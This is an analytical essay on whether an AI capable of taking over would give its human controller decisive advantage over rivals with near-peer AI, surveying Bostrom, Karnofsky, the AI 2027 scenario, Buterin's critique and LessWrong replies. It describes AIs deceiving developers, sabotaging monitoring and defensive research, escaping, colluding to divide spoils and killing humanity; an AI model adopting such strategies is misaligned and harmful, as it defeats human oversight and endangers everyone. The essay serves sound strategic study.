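# Whether an AI's power over humanity would give its human controller power over rivals who also have AI

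## The inference and the objection to it

Writers on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence worry about two ways a very capable AI could leave one party in charge of the world. The first is AI takeover, in which a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend), alone or with other such systems, gains control that humans can neither resist nor reverse. The second is domination by the AI's controller, meaning the person, company, state or alliance whose orders the AI follows. People often infer the second danger from the first. They reason that if an AI could overpower humanity, whoever commands it could overpower everyone else.

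Versions of the conclusion circulate in American politics. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It also cites the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 recommendation that Congress create a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper describes AGI as AI that handles most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be far more capable. Neither the slogan nor the recommendation explains why the winner of the AI race would win everything else. The inference from takeover is one possible explanation.

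Whether an AI can gain power over others depends on who opposes it. Suppose an AI acts alone against humanity as it is now, with states, armies and companies that rely on human staff and ordinary software and own nothing comparable. Now suppose the same AI obeys a government, while an independent rival government, able to resist, owns a system a few months behind. The rival's engineers can use their system to look for intrusions in their networks, design weapons and anticipate the leader's next move. The leading AI is no weaker in this second contest, but it may face a near-peer system, meaning an AI close enough to the best one that its owner can still contest the leader. Most of the dispute is about how far behind a system can fall and still count as a near-peer.

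### The argument in steps

Written out, the inference runs as follows:

1. An AI of some level of capability could disempower humanity.
2. What the AI could do unbidden, it could do on command.
3. The controller would meet the same opposition that the AI would have met alone.
4. So the controller could dominate everyone else.

The meaning of "humanity" changes between step 1 and step 4. In step 1 it usually covers several billion people with no comparable AI on their side, while "everyone else" in step 4 includes people who have one. Step 3, the claim about equal opposition, looks harmless despite this change because the controller's rivals are only a part of humanity, and a force that can beat the whole can presumably beat a part.

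A defender of the inference can repair this by reading step 1 more strongly, so that the AI could disempower humanity even when some states and firms have near-peer systems working for them. Rivals are then much less of a problem for the rest of the argument, but step 1 needs far more evidence. Showing that the AI would outwit people no longer helps much. Rendall and colleagues, for example, compare the hope of controlling a determined superintelligence with the hope that small children could control an adult, or gorillas humans. They are describing people who face a superintelligence unaided, and the comparison is fair for that case. It is little help in judging a contest between two governments, because the people facing the superintelligence would have an almost equally capable AI on their side.

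So one can accept the danger of takeover and still reject the conclusion about controllers. Mateusz takes nearly this position in a LessWrong post written for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, arguing that an AI might be capable of taking over or badly destabilising civilisation without being capable of reliably shifting the geopolitical order in favour of one side, especially at an "acceptable moral cost". A government that refuses to kill millions of people may fail with tools that would be enough for an AI with no such scruple. Some of the difference between the two contests would then come from the controller's restraint. A more ruthless controller would not have that restraint, but would still face opposition from a near-peer system.

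The objection predates the present race. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) opened an online reading group's discussion of a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. One participant allowed that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the world of that time, because the world was "completely unprepared", but said he would be surprised if this were still so once human-level AI looked plausible, unless there was a rapid and unexpected jump in capability. This version of the objection also applies to step 1, because a world that has had time to prepare is harder for a lone AI to overpower.

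A different objection concerns obedience, the subject of step 2. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, argues that advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own, so a plan to use them to win a decisive advantage may be "fundamentally flawed". An AI could be capable of disabling an enemy's air defences without anyone being able to make it do so, or make it stop afterwards. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage through superintelligence could turn international relations from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, into hierarchy, but that a superintelligence that escapes control "might itself become the hierarch".

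The objections about opposition and obedience are independent. A perfectly obedient AI can still face a rival AI that is nearly as powerful, and an AI with no peer can ignore its owner. The consequences also differ. If the AI would not obey, everyone is in danger, including the would-be controller. If rivals can resist, the result may be a stalemate or a war that neither side can win outright.

### An advantage over whom

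The standard term for what is at stake in these arguments is decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom coined in *Superintelligence*. He defined it as "a level of technological and other advantages" that is enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". Someone can hold such an advantage without using it. Domination also requires more than the power to do enormous damage. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* says it may be much harder to achieve than destruction, since the dominant party may have to be safe from existing and future attacks. An AI that wrecked civilisation and perished with it would have disempowered humanity in one sense without achieving domination.

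The definition sets no threshold of intelligence, because the advantage is relative to the holder's opponents. The same entry gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, applies this to AI, arguing that a system need not reach any absolute point to become dominant, since dominance usually depends on the gap between the front-runner and its rivals. The advantage also depends on the holder's own position. Mateusz remarks that an AI able to give the United States or China a decisive advantage might not do the same for Somalia, because the advantage could depend on things that only a superpower has.

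Participants in the 2014 reading group discussed how much more productive AI would have to make a team with a billion-dollar budget before the team could outcompete the rest of the world. The figure they considered was about 10,000-fold. The participant who doubted that the world would stay unprepared replied that even this would leave the team with only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. The same 1,000-fold gain would let a government that already commands a tenth of the world economy far outproduce everyone else. Output is not the same as power, and another participant pointed out that a project might steal, or seize one critical sector, without outgrowing everybody. But the comparison shows that we can't judge whether an AI's improvement would be enough without also knowing how strong the opposition is.

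Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that, to give a state a decisive military advantage, an ASI would have to beat current militaries, the other frontier AI systems that exist when it arrives, and every plausible coalition of the two. This comparison class is fuller than most, and it is close to the strong reading of step 1. They contrast it with how people who favour a race describe the prize, quoting the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Read literally, his claim compares those who have superintelligence with those who don't, so it applies to a rival government that is about to get its own only until that system arrives.

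Much of the literature moves from the AI's power to its owner's within a single phrase. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND researcher's essay on technological leads, summarizes Bostrom's idea in a sentence whose subject is "an AI system, or the actor controlling it". The "or" combines steps 2 and 3. The summary does, however, also require capabilities so far beyond any competitor's that the holder could stop others from catching up. A controller who met that condition would have no near-peers, but it is uncertain whether any controller ever would.

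Mateusz also moves from an AI that holds power to a state that uses AI to hold it, but does so explicitly. The "theoretical DSA-AI thesis" (the initials stand for decisive strategic advantage) holds that it is possible to develop an AI technology that would grant one of today's superpowers such an advantage. The thesis leaves open how hard the technology would be to build, so Mateusz separates it from a "practical" thesis, which holds that the United States could build it in present conditions, and soon enough to justify the investment. One can believe the theoretical thesis and doubt the practical one, as Mateusz does. There may be some possible AI that would let the United States dictate terms to China, but that tells us little about what happens if the United States builds a very good AI while China is building another.

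Other writers start from the state. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a "strategic monopoly" on power, which would upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to one state's will. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out a "dominance doctrine" in which a state uses the advantage it gains from superintelligence to stop all other AI programmes by force. This suggests that the advantage alone would not make the state's position secure, because if it did, the state would have less reason to stop the other programmes.

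Katzke and Futerman reverse the inference. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that ASI would give its owner a decisive advantage over the militaries of great powers, and conclude that losing control of it would threaten the existence of the state that built it. This reasoning is stronger than the forward inference, which starts from opponents who have no comparable AI. The AI they suppose can already defeat opponents with frontier AI of their own, so a single state that has lost control of it seems easier to defeat. The argument isn't conclusive, because an AI that breaks with its government may also lose that government's army and factories.

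### Size and duration

If the advantage is relative to a rival, the leader's power over that rival depends on both the size of the lead and its duration. The size, or capability ratio, is how many times more capable the leader is than the rival at one moment, on some stated measure. The duration is how long the leader stays at least that far ahead. Duration matters because the leader needs time, called the conversion time, to turn better AI into weapons, factories, wealth or political control, and the rival keeps advancing during that time.

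Let r(t) be the capability ratio at time t, R the smallest ratio that would let the leader overpower this particular rival, and C the conversion time. The leader needs r(t) ≥ R throughout the period from some starting time t₀ to t₀ + C. Neither R nor C is a fixed property of the AI. R rises if the rival has nuclear missiles that are hard to find, and C probably falls as the ratio grows, since a much better AI could design and build things faster. The size of a lead can therefore partly substitute for its duration. A hundredfold lead might do in a month what a threefold lead could do only in years, if at all.

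A large gap between the AIs is not enough if it closes too soon. In Wu's hacking example, the leading AI is far enough ahead to break into a rival's system, but it still needs time to take full control, and the rival may find a way to resist during that time. Wu's historical example is the atomic bomb. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. The United States did not gain control of the world, even though no other country had the weapon for a few years.

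The case does not show which quantity was lacking. Wu thinks the gap between the United States and the Soviet Union was too small. In the 2014 reading group, one participant thought the Americans could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with their first few bombs and quickly building more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and would have survived losing a few cities. If he was right, the early arsenal was too small, and the monopoly would have had to last until the arsenal grew. The United States also never tried to dominate the world this way, so unwillingness may explain the outcome as much as weakness does.

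A long lead doesn't give domination either if it is small. A leader that stayed a few months ahead for thirty years could gain plenty of money and prestige, but it would not dominate a rival whose slightly older AI was good enough to keep its missiles hidden and its networks running. Mateusz describes outcomes of this kind. In one, America could win a war against the whole BRICS group, which includes China and Russia, but only with sizable losses. In another, it bargains from strength but still has to compromise. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a military version, which they call subnuclear superweapons. Such a weapon, for example a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a state's critical infrastructure, could bring sweeping advantages but leave the victim's nuclear deterrent intact.

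The doubts that Rendall and colleagues report about decisive advantage fall into the same two groups. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise a nuclear deterrent, and that even ASI would struggle to overcome them. If so, R is very high, perhaps too high to reach. Other analysts hold that espionage could make any advantage short-lived, which is a claim about duration. One objection could apply to a leader even if the other did not.

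The best reply in defense of the inference is that a lead may grow. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, points to two widely read essays, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and the scenario *AI 2027*, that examine how rapid progress could make even a small initial lead decisive. This would happen through an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI research, so that progress keeps accelerating. A rival who starts a few months behind might then face a much larger capability ratio before those months are up. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose a race, agree that speed matters. They argue that if ASI improved military capability only gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep rough parity, so a decisive advantage probably requires an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap. The RAND researcher makes a related distinction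 between being ahead and having a lead that compounds, and builds it into a simulation of two economic blocs. On either account, judging whether one government's six-month lead will be decisive requires knowing whether the gap is growing, and how quickly.

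## The opponents in takeover scenarios

Takeover arguments are of little use for predicting how a controller would fare against rivals with AI if the people in those arguments have no comparable AI. Two well-known arguments make a good test: a 2022 essay about AIs no cleverer than people, and a 2025 scenario about AIs far cleverer than people. In both, people own a great deal of advanced AI when the takeover comes, but it doesn't save them because it is working against them.

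### Outnumbered

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity, by which he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He leaves aside why they would want to. He asks who would win if humans, "for some weird reason", kept building AIs that can do research and make plans as people do, and that coordinate to overthrow humanity.

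The usual answer relies on superintelligence, which could out-plan people, break into their computers and invent better weapons. Karnofsky thinks the danger remains even if AIs are only about as capable as humans, because there could be so many of them. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system can immediately run a huge number of copies on the same machines. Adapting figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second:

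10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of work.

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would be more than a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves, and equal to between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and look for ways to run more copies on each machine, until they numbered in the billions.

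The people defeated in takeover scenarios have plenty of AI. In Karnofsky's main scenario, companies have put AIs to work throughout the economy, and perhaps to operating military drones. The AIs mostly behave well, and the world keeps using them despite a few scattered incidents. Some of them acquire what he calls headquarters, places where humans can't easily switch them off, by recruiting human allies or deceiving the companies whose servers they run on. When the threat becomes clear, people may hesitate to attack a headquarters, much as they would hesitate to attack many small countries today. He compares the last stage to a revolution, in which people who have avoided hopeless, isolated revolts act together once they see a chance to win.

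Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so no single party could bring down civilisation. He calls this a reasonable reply to many horror stories about AI, but thinks it fails in a takeover scenario where the AIs share an interest against humans and are willing to coordinate. "What matters", he writes, "is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans."

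A controller can't count every AI as being on its side, because the rival's AIs belong to the rival. By the same arithmetic, a rival that trains a similar system on a similar budget also gets 300 million copies. A rival that can afford to run only a tenth as many still has 30 million. The leader's tenfold advantage might be enough to win, but it is much smaller than the advantage 300 million AIs would have over a world with none on its side.

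People come closer to having no AI in Karnofsky's second scenario, where they deliberately restrict human-level AI to a tiny part of the available computing power. A single escaped AI could then copy itself onto other machines with little competition for space. He thinks this is in many ways more dangerous than the first scenario. But the defenders have little AI because they chose to restrict it, and a rival state in a race would not do that.

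In an overview of his writing on AI, Karnofsky warns that because AI could be misaligned, we can't treat the problem simply as "Make sure my country builds it before another one does." He doesn't infer that whoever builds the AI would rule the world.

### A superpower on each side

The opponents are easier to identify in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the race, starting three to nine months ahead of the other companies. China's leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of an OpenBrain model (the numbers, produced by training, that a computer needs to run it), and later that year DeepCent is only two or three months behind. Scott Alexander, a co-author, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that China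 "maintains near-parity".

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors explain in a note that in early 2027 OpenBrain has about twice DeepCent's computing power, and the other American companies together have several times as much as DeepCent. Judged by hardware alone, the scenario has plenty of potential near-peers.

The scenario has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it, after hearing that DeepCent is two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. OpenBrain still uses its older AIs as monitors, but two of the three are obsolete and the third is Agent-4 itself.

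For more than two years after that, almost nothing happens that people would recognise as an attack. By the end of 2027, Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders. In AI 2027, it could plausibly attempt a coup at this stage, but it waits because humans could probably still switch it off. A note adds that humans still lead in physical power and have access to nuclear weapons. In 2028 Agent-5 goes on sale to the public and manages a rapid build-up of factories and robots. It also persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and the military gives it a larger role in making weapons to match.

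In mid-2030, the AI kills most people with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors. By then it has captured the government and the media, and it runs an enormous robot economy. Few people could have resisted even if they had understood what was happening.

DeepCent's system matters most for the question about controllers. In early 2028 it is the only party that understands what Agent-5 is doing. It could warn the Chinese government, but it is also misaligned, and the two AIs agree to support each other against humans. It warns Beijing about American weapons, just as Agent-5 warns Washington about Chinese ones. In 2029 the two governments accept a treaty, proposed by their AIs, that replaces both AIs with Consensus-1, a system the AIs designed together. The governments believe that Consensus-1 will look after both countries, but it serves the AIs that designed it and "has no rival".

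Agent-5 makes a deal with its near-peer instead of overpowering it. Yet AI 2027 describes Agent-5 in mid-2028 as far beyond the best human minds in every field, and DeepCent's system a few months earlier as only mildly superhuman. The stated reason for the deal is that the AIs "didn't want to have to fight each other". A story can't show what would really happen, but its writers take AI takeover very seriously, and they still did not write an ending in which the leading AI defeats a slightly weaker one backed by a superpower's resources.

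"AI 2027" doesn't reject the idea of a dominant controller. In its account of late 2027, China's leader "understands" that sufficiently advanced AI could let the United States easily bring about regime change in his country, and OpenBrain's leaders refuse to stop because they think they are winning. The idea goes untested in the race ending because neither government really controls its AI.

### Buterin's critique

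Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the AI's final victory in the AI 2027 scenario is much too easy. He expects superhuman AI to arrive later than 2027 but accepts the scenario's pace for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI's wealth and weapons grow enormously while everybody else's economies and defences hardly improve. The scenario also forecasts that cures for cancer and ageing, and even a way to upload human minds to computers, will exist by 2029. He argues that a civilisation that can do those things should be able to defend itself far better than ours can, and he considers possible defences against disease, hacking and persuasion.

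He proposes combining several measures against disease. Better ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light might cut airborne transmission by a factor of four. Tests that detected infection within hours, so that people could quarantine, might cut it by another factor of three. Even a crude boost to the immune defences of the airways might add a factor of 1.5. Multiplying the three gives 18, which fits his estimate of a 10- to 20-fold reduction. He also wants sensors that detect unfamiliar viruses, so that an outbreak would be hard to hide.

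The reduction applies to R0, the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies out if this number stays below one. Buterin says his measures would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. But his factors are rough illustrations, and multiplying them assumes each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone. The outcome also depends on where in his range the true reduction lies. If each patient would otherwise infect 15 people, a common estimate for measles, a twentyfold reduction ends the outbreak but a tenfold one doesn't.

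He admits that many of these measures look unrealistic on a short timeline with today's slow governments. But in the scenario, the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories and solar panels by 2030. He argues that the second-strongest AI should then be able to put some sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. These measures wouldn't stop every weapon in the story. Tiny armed drones are one exception, although he doubts they could deliver a sudden and complete victory.

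He also doesn't expect people to come through a biological war unharmed. He argues only that if an attack has a high probability of failing at least partially, an AI that is already in a powerful position has good reason not to try it. This fits Agent-5 quite well, since the scenario describes it as caring much more about reliability than about speed. However, an AI that patient could also wait until it controlled the defences.

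Buterin thinks defence will eventually win in computer security, contrary to the common view that defenders can only patch holes as people discover them. Part of his evidence is a fall in the number of bugs per thousand lines of carefully written code, but he got the figures from a survey by an AI research tool, so they are weak evidence. His argument about access to AI is better. If only the attacker has a superintelligent bug-finder, the attacker will find a lot of bugs, but if software developers have one too, they can find and fix the bugs before releasing the code.

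He expects some bugs to survive, because human intentions are complicated and nobody will pay for perfection in unimportant software. He doesn't expect them to survive in the systems that keep people alive. If a hundred million superintelligent copies couldn't make those systems secure, he says, superintelligence would be much less powerful than assumed in the scenario. He knows this is more optimistic than mainstream opinion in the field. He is also talking about the long run, and agrees that in the short term an attacker with exclusive access would have the advantage.

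His answer to superhuman persuasion is similar. He wants a less uniform information system, so that no one could influence everybody through the same few channels. He also wants people to have an AI on their own devices that is explicitly loyal to them, and mentions a Taiwanese app that already checks messages on the user's phone. A person would then face the persuader with the help of "a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer acting on your behalf". Giving everybody one in time would be hard, but he thinks it may be enough to equip the politicians, officials and company staff who make the most important decisions.

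All of this depends on three preconditions:

1. Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control all of them.
2. Consensus-1 can't hack the defences of every other country or city and disable them immediately.
3. Consensus-1 doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to work on defence.

He thinks the first is uncertain and depends on whether governments develop their own systems or all come to rely on one supplier. He intends his arguments about hacking and persuasion to show that the other two are achievable.

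These conditions concern who controls the defences more than how good the defences are. Buterin writes that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else at least somewhat keeps up. He therefore wants the technology to spread, and he worries that building a single dominant AI, even with good intentions, would remove the countermeasures people would need if it turned out to be misaligned. The objection to a controller's dominance, that rivals will have good AI too, is also a point Buterin uses against AI takeover itself.

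### The replies

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, reposted the critique with his comments on the forum LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He agrees with much of it. He shares the worry about treating a single dominant AI as the only path forward, and he suspects that real events would be messier than his story. He also accepts that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular method of attack if it prepared carefully. His main objection is that by 2030 there would be no such company.

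One reason is consolidation. Kokotajlo imagines the leading AIs and their companies spending 2028 absorbing their competitors, partnering with them or driving them out of business. He presents this as his own picture of what happens in the background of the published race ending, which doesn't describe it. It would explain how new medicines and other inventions could arrive without making anyone safer, since two groups of misaligned AIs would produce nearly all of them.

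A controller could use some of the same methods. A company can buy its competitors, and a government can force its own companies to merge. Neither can buy out a foreign government, and in the scenario DeepCent remains a separate power until the AIs make their deal. Consolidation could therefore eliminate a controller's rival firms at home but leave its most dangerous foreign rivals in place.

Kokotajlo's second reason is that nobody in the race ending ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, though OpenBrain wrongly thinks it has. So nobody has a trustworthy analyser to give to politicians. DeepCent may have an AI that could compete with OpenBrain's, but DeepCent has raced just as hard, its AI is also misaligned, and American leaders wouldn't trust a Chinese analyser anyway. Kokotajlo also expects that the extra work of making an AI trustworthy would put a company more than three months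 behind, though he and Tom Davidson disagree about how long a delay defenders could withstand.

Abram Demski extends the point about loyalty to defensive technology. In this scenario, he says, all new defensive technology would come from AIs, and the best AIs have formed a coalition. They could fail to produce an invention that would prevent the takeover, or produce a poor version of it. Having hundreds of companies instead of a handful might not help, because they would all train their AIs with similar methods on similar data.

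Davidson doubts that an AI could hold back defensive work without anyone noticing. OpenBrain's staff could ask their AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for the same. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, this would be evidence of misalignment, and the staff could train the AI not to do it again. Kokotajlo replies that the AI could loudly support all sorts of defensive projects except the ones that would stop it. He says outside experts could already list governance reforms that OpenAI isn't making, yet there is no consensus that this proves bad intentions.

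Lukas Finnveden thinks that OpenBrain's staff would have much more influence over their AI than a few critics have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agrees that things would be different if everyone at the company distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted it and a few junior employees who didn't. So they disagreed mainly about whether people would become suspicious in time. A controller's foreign rivals would be suspicious from the start. Chinese generals, for example, would refuse to let an American AI run their air defences even without evidence that it was misaligned.

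Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts whether people would build the defences at all. He has asked those who expect defensive AI to stay ahead why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions brought on by chatbots. That is a fair question about a public that doesn't yet see the danger, but it applies less to a government that knows who its enemy is and has a defence budget.

Kokotajlo also argues that a country could survive an attack and still lose the war. Even if a superintelligence couldn't hack France's power grid and computer networks, France would still have to beat a huge army of robots and drones built in the United States and China. Finnveden points out that Buterin's first precondition is meant to deal with this, because Consensus-1 might not control every armed force, even within the United States. But he doubts that police forces with their own AIs could compete with the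 national military, and thinks it more plausible that the government would buy military AI from several companies. Kokotajlo agrees that the United States could build its forces to withstand a misaligned AI, but he expects it not to, because doing so would slow it down in the race with China and its leaders would already trust OpenBrain's AIs.

Of these replies, the one about armies best supports the view that a controller could dominate the world. A loyal AI running the same factories could build the same robots and drones, which might defeat even a rival with excellent computer security. The size of the leader's industry would then matter as well as the quality of its AI. But to dominate, a controller would have to make France submit, and France might prevent that just by holding out.

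Finnveden worries more that the AIs would collude. Even if several companies developed their AIs independently, the AIs might all be misaligned and might overthrow humanity together and "divide the spoils". Davidson asks why an AI wouldn't side with a group of humans instead. A single defector could expose all the others. Humans can also offer deals openly and back them with legal institutions, while AIs planning to break the law would have more trouble trusting one another's promises. A commenter called GideonF suggests that an AI expecting a third of the universe's accessible resources from a three-way split might prefer to help humans defeat the other two AIs in return for 80 percent.

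Thane Ruthenis thinks that no such deal would be real, because unaided humans couldn't enforce it or check that the superintelligence meant to keep it, and the AI might rig any tools it gave them for checking. Finnveden supports offering deals but doesn't think they would reliably prevent a takeover. He sees a less than 50 percent chance that humans would credibly offer AIs a large share of future resources, even if doing so would save humanity. Davidson answers that only a few people would have to agree to give up resources and that some AIs might settle for much less, but the two did not resolve the question.

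The argument about controllers may not depend on whether AIs would collude. Misaligned AIs can collude because they could all gain by taking what humans have. If an American AI and a Chinese AI are each loyal to their own government, neither has anything to gain from overthrowing both governments, and any deal between the AIs is a deal between the governments. Collusion could make a takeover possible in a world with many AIs of nearly equal capability, but it doesn't help a controller whose rivals' AIs are loyal to the rivals.

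### Three kinds of opponent

The opponents in these arguments have no AI, a disloyal AI, or a loyal AI nearly as good as the leader's.

In the comparisons with gorillas and small children, the AI's opponents are people without AI, and the same is more or less true in Karnofsky's scenario of deliberate restraint. An AI that can beat such opponents might also give its controller power over the many countries that have no advanced AI, provided that the AI obeys its controller and nobody better equipped protects those countries.

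In Karnofsky's main scenario and the race ending of *AI 2027*, people have AI that is disloyal to them. They may be worse off than people with no AI, because they have trusted it with their defences. A human controller could benefit from the same weakness if other countries rented their AI from the controller. In a follow-up scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the United States offers other governments computing power and access to its best AI. Many accept, but others refuse because it would make them dependent on the United States. A state that accepted and had no other AI would have given up much of the independence that makes a rival dangerous.

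People in a takeover scenario resemble a controller's strongest rivals only if they have AI that is loyal to them and nearly as good as the AI taking over. Buterin's critique assumes that such people exist, but the race ending leaves them out. The follow-up scenario includes them by starting with two American companies only one month behind OpenBrain. One of them, Elaris Labs, builds an AI that is on the side of humans. OpenBrain's Agent-4 is still misaligned, and it allies with China's misaligned AI. The American government shuts Agent-4 down and then, seeing that China has pulled ahead, transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. But Agent-4 has already escaped, and it publishes its own weights and offers its help to other governments.

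In this version the misaligned AIs estimate their chance of taking over at only 10 percent, and they know it will fall as Elaris's AI improves. But they have enough weapons to do terrible damage, so they offer a deal. The Chinese AI gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and the American AI and the humans it represents get Earth and the remaining quarter.

The scenario's main author, Steven, thinks a loyal AI has some advantages over a misaligned one. It can tell the truth about itself and get more help from humans, including the use of their computers. A misaligned AI can act without permission and exploit any field in which attack is easier than defence. But two rival governments with loyal AIs would both have the advantage of human support.

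Steven, who wrote the scenario, finds it equally plausible that the bargain would collapse into a world war, and says he chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to model. Kokotajlo, commenting on the scenario, finds the ending a little too optimistic and suggests that the United States might instead have kept racing and "won everything".

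## What changes when a human gives the orders

Step 2 of the inference is that an AI could do on command whatever it could do on its own. Bostrom comes close to this view in *Superintelligence*, where he writes that a project controlling the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage, although "the more immediate locus of the power is in the system itself". He then describes a takeover by a system that acts for itself in a world where it has no peers. Under human orders, the same system would work for someone with a body, colleagues, subjects and a legal position, and each of these affects what the system could achieve.

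The table compares the two cases, assuming the same system and the same rivals.

| Difference | A misaligned AI | A human controller with the same system | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as winning | People can't interfere, whether alive or dead | People obey, and enough survives to be worth ruling | AI |
| Retaliation and disease | Germs can't infect it, and copies may survive the loss of some data centres | The controller and its population can die | AI |
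| Obedience | It pursues its own goals | Staff have to test and monitor the AI, which takes time | AI |
| Speed of decisions | It acts when it is ready | People approve the important steps | AI |
| Readiness to use an advantage | It may accept gambles that most people would refuse | Caution, conscience, cost and fear of colleagues may all get in the way | AI |
| Money, chips, officials and armed forces | It has to earn or steal them, or persuade people to hand them over | It may already command them by law | Controller |
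| Secrecy | It has to hide its aims, and perhaps its existence, until it is strong | It can build in the open, though rivals will notice | Controller, mostly |

### Ruling is harder than destroying

An AI takeover is complete once humans can neither resist nor reverse it, so killing everyone would complete it. A human controller usually wants more than an end to resistance. Rulers want taxes, food, soldiers and working cities, and they depend on other people for all of them. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the Forethought institute, gives an example from Ghana in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025). Soldiers had taken power there, but so many parts of society disliked how they governed that the soldiers handed power back to a more democratic regime.

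Davidson thinks very powerful AI would weaken this constraint, because a ruler could replace uncooperative people with machines. That would help a controller only once machines could do most of the work, including physical work, and only where the controller could install them.

The controller can also be killed. The biological weapons that kill most people in *AI 2027* don't harm software, but a government that released them would endanger its own citizens and probably its own leaders. Nuclear deterrence relies on a similar weakness, because a rival can threaten cities the controller cares about. An AI with copies in several countries could keep running after losing a data centre.

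This difference is smaller while people still run the power stations and chip factories that the AI depends on. A nuclear war at that stage might destroy the AI as well.

### The price of obedience

A controller has to do enough work on its AI to be confident that it will follow orders. If that work delays a company by more than three months, as Kokotajlo expects, a controller with a two-month lead would lose all of it unless its rival stopped to do the same work. The controller could skip the work, but then it might soon lose control of the AI. A misaligned AI faces part of this problem too, because it has to make sure that its successors share its goals, though it may be better at this than people are.

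People also take time to make decisions, so an AI that needs a human's approval is slower than one acting alone. Suppose an AI does fifty days of human work in a day. If it has to wait a day for a general's signature, it loses fifty days of work on anything that depends on the answer. The general could save some of that time by approving a whole campaign in advance, but the AI would then have more opportunities to disobey him or do something he didn't intend.

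### Why people might leave an advantage unused

Bostrom asks whether a project with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to create a singleton, his term for a single agency that can solve all the world's major coordination problems. A singleton could be, for example, a democratic world government, a tyranny or a dominant AI. He gives several reasons why people might hold back, and thinks those reasons may apply less strongly to an AI.

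People usually value extra resources less as they acquire more. Bostrom says that a state will typically not risk losing all its territory for a 10 percent chance of expanding tenfold. That gamble would leave its territory unchanged on average (0.1 × 10 = 1), so a state that cared only about its average territory would be indifferent. But if a state values territory in proportion to its square root, ten times as much land is worth only about 3.2 times as much to it, and it will want at least a 32 percent chance of success before it gambles. An AI whose goals had no diminishing returns might accept any chance above 10 percent.

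In Katja Grace's reading group, one participant applied this reasoning to the American nuclear monopoly. He thought the United States would probably have turned down an even chance of global hegemony or destruction, but an AI might have taken it if it wasn't averse to risk and sought resources far beyond Earth.

People don't always try to get the best average result. They settle for outcomes that are good enough, refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit, or behave as they think someone in their position should. They are also unsure what would happen. Bostrom notes that even successful revolutions often fail to produce what their leaders promised, so people hesitate to do something irreversible that nobody has tried.

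Another reason is that conspirators can't trust one another. In Bostrom's example, 60 members of a group of 100 could seize power and disenfranchise the other 40. Then 35 of the 60 could do the same to the other 25, and 20 of those 35 could do it to the other 15. Anyone who sees this coming has a good reason to uphold the existing rules. A single unified AI wouldn't have this problem, but many AIs with different goals might.

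The harm that conquest would do also matters. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated launching or threatening a nuclear first strike to preserve the American monopoly. Conquering the world that way would have done enormous moral and human harm. In 1946 the United States instead proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would have given up its monopoly and an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology. Stalin rejected the plan because other countries could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union and its allies.

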